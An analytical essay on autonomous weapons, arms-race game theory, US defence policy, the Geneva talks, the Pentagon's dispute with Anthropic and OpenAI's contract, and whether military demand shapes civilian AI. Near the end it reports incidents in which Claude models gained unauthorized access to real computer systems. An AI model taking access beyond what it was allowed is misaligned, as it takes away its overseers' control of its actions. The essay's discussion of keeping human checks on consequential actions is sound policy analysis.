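A rival's autonomous weapons force an army to build its own only if they give the rival a large advantage that nothing cheaper can offset. Weapons that choose their own targets have not yet shown an advantage that large in the war in Ukraine. But a government that wrongly believes its rival is ahead may join an arms race anyway, and it has few ways to check what the rival's software does.

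### A game with two players

Suppose two equally strong hostile states each decide whether to keep human approval for every attack or to delegate the choice of targets to their weapons. If both keep approval, each scores zero. A state that delegates loses 2 points through accidents and mistaken attacks. If both delegate, each loses one more point, because one side's weapons may trigger the other's. If only one delegates, it also gains a military advantage, and its rival suffers a loss.

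The table gives one state's score under three assumptions about that advantage. The numbers are only illustrative.

| What the two states do | Gain 5, rival loses 5 | Gain 1, rival loses 1 | Gain 1, rival loses 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep approval | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this state delegates | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| Only the rival delegates | −5 | −1 | −5 |
| Both delegate | −3 | −3 | −3 |

In the first case, a state does better by delegating, whatever its rival does. It scores 3 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −3 instead of −5 if the rival delegates. Both states therefore delegate and score −3, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither delegated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation that advocates of autonomy usually have in mind.

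If the advantage is small, as in the second case, a state does better by keeping human approval even when its rival has delegated, scoring −1 instead of −3. Unreliable software can also make keeping approval the better choice when the advantage is large. If accidents and mistakes subtract 6 points instead of 2 in the first case, a state that copies its rival scores −7, while one that keeps approval scores −5.

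In the third case, being left behind is much worse than being ahead is good. This might describe a state that has no wish to conquer anyone but could lose its capital. With these numbers, such a state should delegate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will, and hold back if it thinks the chance is lower. Two states that both want restraint can therefore end up in a race if each misjudges the other.

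Petraeus and Flanagan in effect assume the first case when they claim that the side waiting for approval will lose. The evidence from Ukraine fits the second case better for attacks on vehicles, because terminal guidance already solves many of the problems that jamming causes and approving targets takes only a small part of a drone crew's time. A war over the western Pacific, with satellites out of action and moving targets far from any operator, could look more like the first case.

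The game also leaves out the choices between full autonomy and none. A state can let machines fire at missiles while people approve attacks on trucks, or it can delegate firing decisions for ten minutes in one valley. A rival's success with one kind of autonomy is a reason to consider that kind, but it is weak evidence about the others.

### Copying a weapon or countering it

An army that copies a rival's drone can destroy the rival's trucks in return. This may restore the balance of losses, and the threat of retaliation may deter some attacks, but the army still needs other means to protect its own trucks, such as nets, guns, decoys or interceptors.

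Suppose in the first case a state spends 1 point on such defences and they cut its loss from 5 to 1. It then scores −2, which is better than the −3 it would get by copying. If the rival's gain also falls to 1, the rival scores −1 and would have done better not to delegate. Good defences can remove the reason for a race if the rival can see them in time.

Autonomy defeats one defence, the jamming of the control link. Guns and nets work just as well against a drone that chose its own target as against one with a pilot. Ukraine shot down most of the Russian attack drones launched in November 2026 without needing autonomous strike drones. An attack too fast or too large for humans to approve each shot may still force the defender to automate its air defences. The defender would then be following the attacker into autonomy, but with weapons that shoot at drones and missiles rather than at vehicles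 with people in them.

Armies do copy weapons that work. After Russia's fibre-optic drones got past Ukrainian jammers, Ukrainian units bought large numbers of their own. In that case, competition spread a weapon that a human pilot still controls.

In a memorandum of 5 November, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). This gives officials a reason to approve requests quickly, because the order as reported doesn't require them to record the risks of action in the same way.

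### American money, commands and rules

The United States has expanded its plans for drones and other uncrewed weapons. The Pentagon formed a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group with a budget of about $225 million, then requested about $54 billion for the group for 2027, roughly 240 times as much. Congress decides how much to grant. The total doesn't show how much would go to weapons that choose their own targets, since "autonomous" in a budget often covers anything without a crew.

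In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service will also set up a component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The team building the Autonomous Warfare Command set its deadlines on 30 November. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January and begin operations by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass a law. The command's stated mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons in large numbers and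 win the "cost exchange". The part that Vincent quotes does not require the weapons to select targets.

Hegseth's team calls itself Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army. The later history of the Hundred Years' War suggests that a country doesn't have to copy its enemy's new weapon. France raised its own archers in 1448, but it won the last major battle, at Castillon in 1453, largely with cannon.

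#### The order to rewrite the directive

The clearest official use of the argument about rivals is in NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, in which President Trump asserts that competitors use AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He doesn't conclude that American forces should do the same. He promises faster adoption alongside rigorous oversight, and orders agencies to test their AI systems.

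The memorandum ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, and that update appears to be overdue. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year, and the CSIS analysts Bondar and Mande note that it has never had a fixed revision cycle before. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some policy changes may never become public.

Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American service members and allies. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risks if the new text shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. In the game, a state that cuts testing to get ahead in the race makes delegating more harmful to itself, and may turn a small advantage into a loss.

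In April the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that allows AI a larger role in designating targets, according to Bloomberg's reporting on internal documents, relayed by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. Designating a target is a different step from authorizing an attack on it, so the change doesn't by itself make any weapon autonomous.

#### The Senate's draft

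The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill five days after NSPM-11. The draft would write the directive's senior review into law and require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place.

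The draft would forbid any use of autonomy or AI in a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, though Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that ban in a separate bill.

Republicans on the committee accepted most of this language from a Democratic bill, so senators of both parties seem to think that the United States can compete without giving up these controls. It is less certain that the Pentagon could carry them out, because the draft gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

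### Russia, China and Ukraine

American officers often describe their rivals as less scrupulous. Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general, told Schogol, a reporter for Task & Purpose, that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI, while the United States does not. His example, a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically, is crude and closer to a landmine than to a drone that hunts tanks. Coffman's statement is better evidence of what an American general believes than of what those four countries have built. Such beliefs matter whether or not they are accurate, because in the third case of the game a one-in-three suspicion is enough to start a race.

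Russia has given its rivals better grounds for suspicion by using drones such as the V2U. Investigators have recovered V2Us that had no means of contacting an operator. At the United Nations, Russia has argued for years that existing law is sufficient and has opposed new binding rules.

China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons is less restrictive than it sounds. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by a list of features that included being impossible to stop once started and learning on their own beyond what people expected. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China could support the ban and still build almost everything that the American directive counts as autonomous.

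Ukraine comes closest to the third case. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the world was in the most destructive arms race in its history because this one includes AI. He warned that drones would soon attack people with no human involved, and said global rules on AI in weapons were as urgent as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. His government also wants cheap drones that find and destroy targets by themselves. These positions are compatible, because a country under invasion can sincerely prefer that neither side have a weapon and still refuse to go without it if its enemy has it.

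### What governments agreed in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and booby traps. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, countries at the U.N. talks in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draft a text, but that the countries left open whether it will be legally binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, points out that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

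Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had set no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. The United States had instead proposed five years of work toward a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

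The two military powers that resisted are among those whose restraint would matter most to other states. A treaty without them could still bind its members and make some exports harder, but it would do little for a state that fears Russian drones. The two-year timetable is also slow compared with how fast the weapons are developing. By the time the experts finish, the Pentagon should have completed two annual reviews of the directive.

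### Checking a rival's software

Restraint is easier to keep up if each side can detect cheating. Suppose two states in the first case agree to keep human approval, and one secretly delegates. In a long war, it scores 3 each year until the other side finds out and delegates too, then −3 each year after that. Cheating leaves it better off if the secret lasts for more than half of the years its government cares about. A single surprise attack could decide the war much sooner.

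Nuclear inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

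A drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't can have identical hardware. Inspectors could examine the software, but an army could replace it an hour after they left. If software on a distant server chooses the targets, as Bondar and Mande expect, the drone may contain no evidence. Armies also have a good reason to keep their code secret, since an enemy who studied it could learn how to fool it. Fujimoto and Benz add that methods for interpreting neural networks are too immature to provide proof that experts would generally accept.

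A drone without a modem, like some of the recovered V2Us, can't receive approval in flight. But finding a modem on a drone is weak evidence that it waits for approval, because the army may never use the modem.

In 2013, Altmann and another physicist, Mark Gubrud, proposed a way to check after an attack whether a human had controlled the weapon. Each weapon system would keep a sealed record of every attack, including the operator's commands, and the state would deposit a short digital fingerprint of the record with an international body. Changing even one character of the record would change the fingerprint, so if someone later questioned an attack, inspectors could ask for the record and check whether anyone had altered it. The fingerprint can't prove that the record was accurate when it was made, and a state could fail to record an attack. The scheme would still make a cover-up harder, and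 it could use the records that the Senate committee wants American weapons to keep.

Where verification is too weak for a treaty, states can try confidence-building measures, which reduce mistrust without limiting weapons. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2020 proposal by Horowitz and colleagues for more openness about military AI research. States could also publish their testing standards, or warn each other before exercises with automatic defences switched on. Such measures would help most in the third case, where a government races only because it suspects its rival. They would do little in the first, where a state gains by delegating even if it is certain the other side won't.

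Easy verification doesn't guarantee restraint either. Warheads and launchers are much easier to verify than software, yet New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

States have sometimes given up a weapon without being able to inspect one another. In October 1995 members of the same convention banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already offering such a weapon for sale, and the Pentagon cancelled one of its own laser programmes that month. China, Russia and the United States all eventually joined the ban, which has no inspections. The ban depends on what a laser is designed to do, so armies may still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs, even though these can damage eyes. A ban can therefore succeed even when the technical boundary is unclear.

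But blinding lasers offered little that a rifle didn't, so they belong to the second case of the game, and armies lost almost nothing by holding back. Armies would lose more by giving up autonomous weapons that target soldiers, at least once the software works, because both sides in Ukraine already use piloted drones against individual soldiers every day.

The landmine ban is a harder test, since mines are cheap and useful to a defender. Campaigners and sympathetic governments negotiated it outside the consensus forum, and more than 160 states eventually joined, though not the United States, Russia or China. Members destroyed tens of millions of stored mines, and most kept to the ban for a quarter of a century even though some of their potential enemies had never signed. This is strong evidence that a state doesn't always have to match its rivals.

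Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty. All five border Russia and cited the threat from it. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its participation. The great majority of members have stayed, but few of them expect an invasion.

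## Whether military demand changes how civilian AI is built

Military demand has changed the terms on which American AI companies let armed forces use their models, and at least one company has built separate models for national security customers. There is little sign so far that military demand has changed the models civilians use.

Military demand could change civilian AI in several ways. A company might meet an army's contract requirements by changing its product for everyone. Military funding could draw researchers toward military problems, and large military orders could influence what chip and software makers produce. Companies could also drop their own rules against weapons work. Civilian developers might conclude from the weapons debate that AI that waits for human decisions always loses.

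### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The contract route is the best documented, because a negotiation between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ended in court. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million with both bans in place.

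That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's three million staff, and the Pentagon asked for permission to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general policy in the AI strategy issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model does not behave as people intend.

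Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. But he thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. On surveillance, he objected that "lawful" is a weak limit because agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life.

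The Pentagon's main argument was about who should decide. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later complained in a memo that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He was referring to a December meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans.

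If that account is right, Michael had a fair point, because a commander can't wait for a company to answer the phone during an attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute argues more broadly that a vendor's power to withhold a critical technology, or set conditions on its use, is a risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the department took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use.

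Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the bans. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was indispensable. He refused, saying that the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on the two bans, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026).

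On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that this ban, taken literally, would have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it needs to survive. The formal letter that followed was much narrower. Anthropic told customers that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

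### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She found that the company cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. She set aside the designation under one law and blocked the government-wide ban, but confirmed that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers.

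The appeals court in Washington had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial management of the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

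The majority read the law as covering any manipulation of a product that could deny its function, whatever the motive. They did not consider Anthropic's lack of a kill switch decisive, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon has to install new versions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product.

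On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November, so the second designation remained in force.

### What OpenAI accepted

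OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists any use of the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons as a red line. The published contract wording is narrower, since it lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, so this clause alone might exclude very little.

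OpenAI adds that the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes could not loosen its limits. This protection would matter because the White House ordered a new version of the directive in June. But in the weapons passage OpenAI published, only the sentence about testing cites the directive by date, while the clause on human control refers only to "Department policy".

The agreement's technical limits are stricter. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud and does not install them on edge devices, such as a drone's onboard computer. It concludes that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model on board. OpenAI also runs its own safety software and has staff with security clearances working alongside the Pentagon.

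This is right for a drone that has lost its link. But if the link works, a model on a distant server could still choose the drone's targets, and OpenAI's safety software or staff would have to notice and stop it.

| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Banned for lethal use | Banned where law or policy requires human control |
| Where the model runs | On systems of the Pentagon or its contractors | In the cloud only |
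| Company's view of how the Pentagon uses it | No direct view | Checks by its own software and staff |
| Company's technical means to enforce limits | None after installation | Safety software that it can update |

Michael feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but this is a weaker explanation for the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic because the department signed with a company that kept more technical control than Anthropic had. The wording about lawful use probably mattered more. The appeals court likewise concluded, when it rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

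### New permissions or a new model?

Lin's order calls Anthropic's two bans "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means to enforce, so dropping them would not have required any change to Claude.

The Pentagon's earlier demand led to changes in a product. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene while it is happening, but Claude Gov's monitoring can't intervene and only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. The models also seem to differ in what they refuse. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts, which the order attributes to the agency using the commercial model instead of a tailored one.

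So a government customer can get a model that behaves differently. This is as much evidence against spillover into civilian models as for it, because Anthropic could meet the demand with a separate version and leave the commercial safeguards in place.

The January strategy could influence design further. Hegseth ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" and made them a main criterion for buying models. He also demanded new models within 30 days of their public release. That leaves a company little time to build and test a separate military version, so it may prefer one model that satisfies both markets. The objectivity tests could then influence how it trains its civilian model, but they concern what Hegseth calls ideological tuning, not whether a model acts without approval. The 30-day rule may also have the opposite effect, since it commits the Pentagon to using whatever companies have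 just built for civilians.

If training a limit into a new version of a model can count as manipulation under the appeals ruling, companies that want military contracts have another reason to leave the limit out. The majority cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

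Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing. At the hearing in May, two judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were reason enough for the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Every large AI model is somewhat unpredictable, so by that reasoning a ban would depend a good deal on whether the government trusts the company. Even so, a company could remove limits from its military version only.

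### Money, staff and pledges

A customer that pays enough can influence what a company builds. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. Amodei writes that the company had given up several hundred million dollars by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, so it could afford to lose the Pentagon's money.

The penalties were a bigger threat, because they could frighten away other customers. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. The company had said no punishment would change its position on the two bans, and it kept them. In November it went public in what the Associated Press called the biggest share offering ever. A smaller company that depended on a few military contractors would find it much harder to refuse.

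Staff can bring military priorities into a company or resist them. OpenAI's agreement puts some of its engineers and safety researchers to work on the Pentagon's problems, and they may bring back ideas that change its other products. But employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Staff resistance shaped Google's policy for years. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video for the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed those pledges in February 2025. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika justified the new principles by citing global competition for leadership in AI, and wrote that democracies should lead.

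That is close to the argument about rivals that advocates of autonomous weapons make. The change affected what Google may sell and to whom, but it did not require Google to alter Gemini, its general-purpose model, for civilian users. The old pledge may still have limited design indirectly, because a company that refuses weapons work has no reason to build functions for it. To show that dropping the pledge changed civilian AI, someone would have to find a function that Google developed for the military and then put into its ordinary products.

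### Which way the technology moves

Most recent AI technology has moved from civilian to military use. Maaike Verbruggen's 2019 article on civilian innovation and autonomous weapons discusses how armed forces draw on commercial advances in AI. Russian drones, for example, contain civilian computers and free software. Hegseth's strategy is to take advantage of the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into AI. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by Annett and Giordano, cites the plan to bring commercial language models such as Grok onto the Pentagon's networks.

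Progress in the small networks that guide drones has little effect on chatbots, since a better tank detector doesn't make a chatbot more likely to act without permission.

Military money has shaped civilian AI before. In 2004 and 2005 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held desert races for driverless cars. Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning team in 2005, later started Google's self-driving car project. Apple's voice assistant Siri also grew out of a DARPA programme to build a software assistant. In both cases the military paid for research before there was much of a civilian market.

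Today military demand is more likely to influence equipment that few civilians are buying yet, such as small, rugged computers that can navigate without a satellite signal. Mining and farming companies might use them in machines that have to keep working when they lose their communications link. The spillover would mostly be in navigation, and the machines could still stop and wait for a person before doing anything dangerous.

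### Agents for planning and paperwork

The Pentagon is also buying agentic AI, which can take many steps toward a goal without needing approval for each one. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each, partly to develop such agents. The January strategy added two projects: Agent Network, which is meant to support commanders from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks, and Enterprise Agents, which is for the department's administrative work. Hegseth wanted the first demonstrations within six months.

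Agent Network could let software handle more of an attack. An agent might combine reports, propose a target, choose a drone and prepare the order, leaving a person to approve the result. Enterprise Agents is much closer to what ordinary companies already want, since an agent that compares invoices does much the same job for an army as for a supermarket.

Anthropic has kept working on AI agents despite its exclusion from military orders. It has announced a preview of a shared standard that would let agents operate physical devices safely, starting with research laboratories and manufacturers. This is rough evidence that military orders are not the main force behind agentic AI. If they were, losing them should have reduced the company's interest in agents.

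The test is weak, because it covers one company for less than a year and the exclusion was incomplete. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model by April. Still, Anthropic behaved as one would expect if commercial customers were already paying enough for agents.

### From weapons to AI in general

The broadest version of the argument is that if a weapon that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't, perhaps any AI system that waits for people will lose to one that acts by itself. This version does not depend on military contracts.

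In a well-known 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues that AI agents will beat tool AIs, which only give information or predictions and leave every action to people. Agents can act without waiting for a person, which gives their owners an economic advantage. They can also learn better, because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think.

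Neither reason depends on war. If Gwern is right, companies already have enough incentive to build agents, and military demand would add little. His second reason also leaves room for human control. An AI system could choose its own reading and run its own tests in a closed environment, but still need permission before it sends money or changes a power station's settings. A bounded AI system, which works on defined tasks and leaves consequential decisions to people, can therefore keep much of the learning advantage, though it loses some speed when its actions affect the outside world.

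How much human approval slows a civilian AI system depends on what people have to approve. Suppose a coding agent works through 200 steps in an hour. If a person takes 30 seconds to approve each step, the job takes 160 minutes. If the person only reviews the finished work, for ten minutes, it takes 70. Switching to a final review therefore saves 90 minutes, and dropping that review as well would save only ten more. At $60 an hour, the review costs $10. If one job in 100 contains a mistake that the reviewer would catch, the review pays for itself when those mistakes cost more than $1,000 on average.

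Companies face strong commercial pressure to let agents take many steps unsupervised, but much weaker pressure to remove the last check on consequential work. Agents make serious mistakes. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

The military case for removing the last human check rests on conditions that most civilian systems don't share. A hospital or a bank usually has a working connection to its software that nobody is jamming. If an AI system proposes changing a patient's medicine or approving a loan, the decision can usually wait minutes or hours for a person to review it. The delay may put the organization behind a faster competitor, but it doesn't give an enemy time to destroy it, as a delay in combat can.

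The weapons also show that a machine can act without approval and still be narrow. The Phalanx gun, for example, can fire without approval but can't plan a campaign or write software. A research agent might plan its own work for hours and have no authority to spend money. Evidence that a gun must fire without permission therefore doesn't show that a general-purpose agent should have wide powers.

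#### Cyber defence and trading

Cyber defence is the closest civilian parallel. An attacker can move through a network in minutes, try to deceive the defender's software and cut analysts off from their own systems. If malicious software encrypts 300 files a second, a company loses 90,000 files in the five minutes its analyst takes to respond, so it makes sense to let software disconnect an infected computer immediately.

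But disconnecting a computer is usually easy to undo. If the software is wrong, an employee loses an hour of work. The same reasoning would not justify letting the software act without human approval to shut down a hospital's whole network or attack the computer that the intrusion seemed to come from.

Automated trading has an even shorter deadline. The fastest programs place orders in far less than a thousandth of a second, so no person can approve each one. Traders instead set limits for the software in advance, much as a commander does for a weapon that will lose its communications link. In 2010 American regulators adopted a rule that requires brokers to check orders automatically against such limits before sending them to an exchange. Even so, in August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out unintended orders for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $400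 million.

Automated trading and automated cyber defence both support the narrower claim that people can't approve every action when systems compete at machine speed. But trading firms automated for profit and companies automated their cyber defences to stop intruders, so neither example shows that military demand causes this in civilian life. Both also suggest that developers can give software authority over fast, limited actions and keep people in charge of the rest.

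#### Military secrecy

Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a different kind of spillover in their 2024 paper *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They worry that governments that see AI as a source of military power will restrict research and the exchange of ideas on national security grounds. Civilian AI could then change because researchers publish less and fewer outsiders can check their work, even if no company copies a feature from a weapon.

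This seems more likely than a drone's targeting software turning into a civilian assistant. But the Pentagon also has reason to avoid such restrictions, because it relies on commercial companies to keep producing better models and wants each one within a month.

### What would count as spillover

The clearest evidence would be a change that a developer made to a civilian model because of a military requirement. For example, a company might train its model to stop asking for confirmation before irreversible actions, first for the Pentagon and then for everyone, and internal documents might show that the military contract was the reason. Merely letting soldiers use the existing model for more purposes would not change how it is built.

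If a company removed a safeguard soon after signing a military contract, the timing alone would not show that military demand was the cause, since commercial customers are asking for more capable agents too. Researchers could compare companies with and without large military contracts. If both groups removed the same safeguard in the same year, competition for ordinary customers would be a more likely cause. If only the military suppliers removed it, and did so soon after signing, the case that military demand caused the change would be much stronger.

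Researchers would also need to check who lost control, because a company that lets its civilian agent work longer between approvals may still be able to stop it remotely. If military customers persuaded companies to deliver models that work out of contact, and the companies then sold the same models to civilians, they would lose the ability to stop them remotely in civilian use as well.
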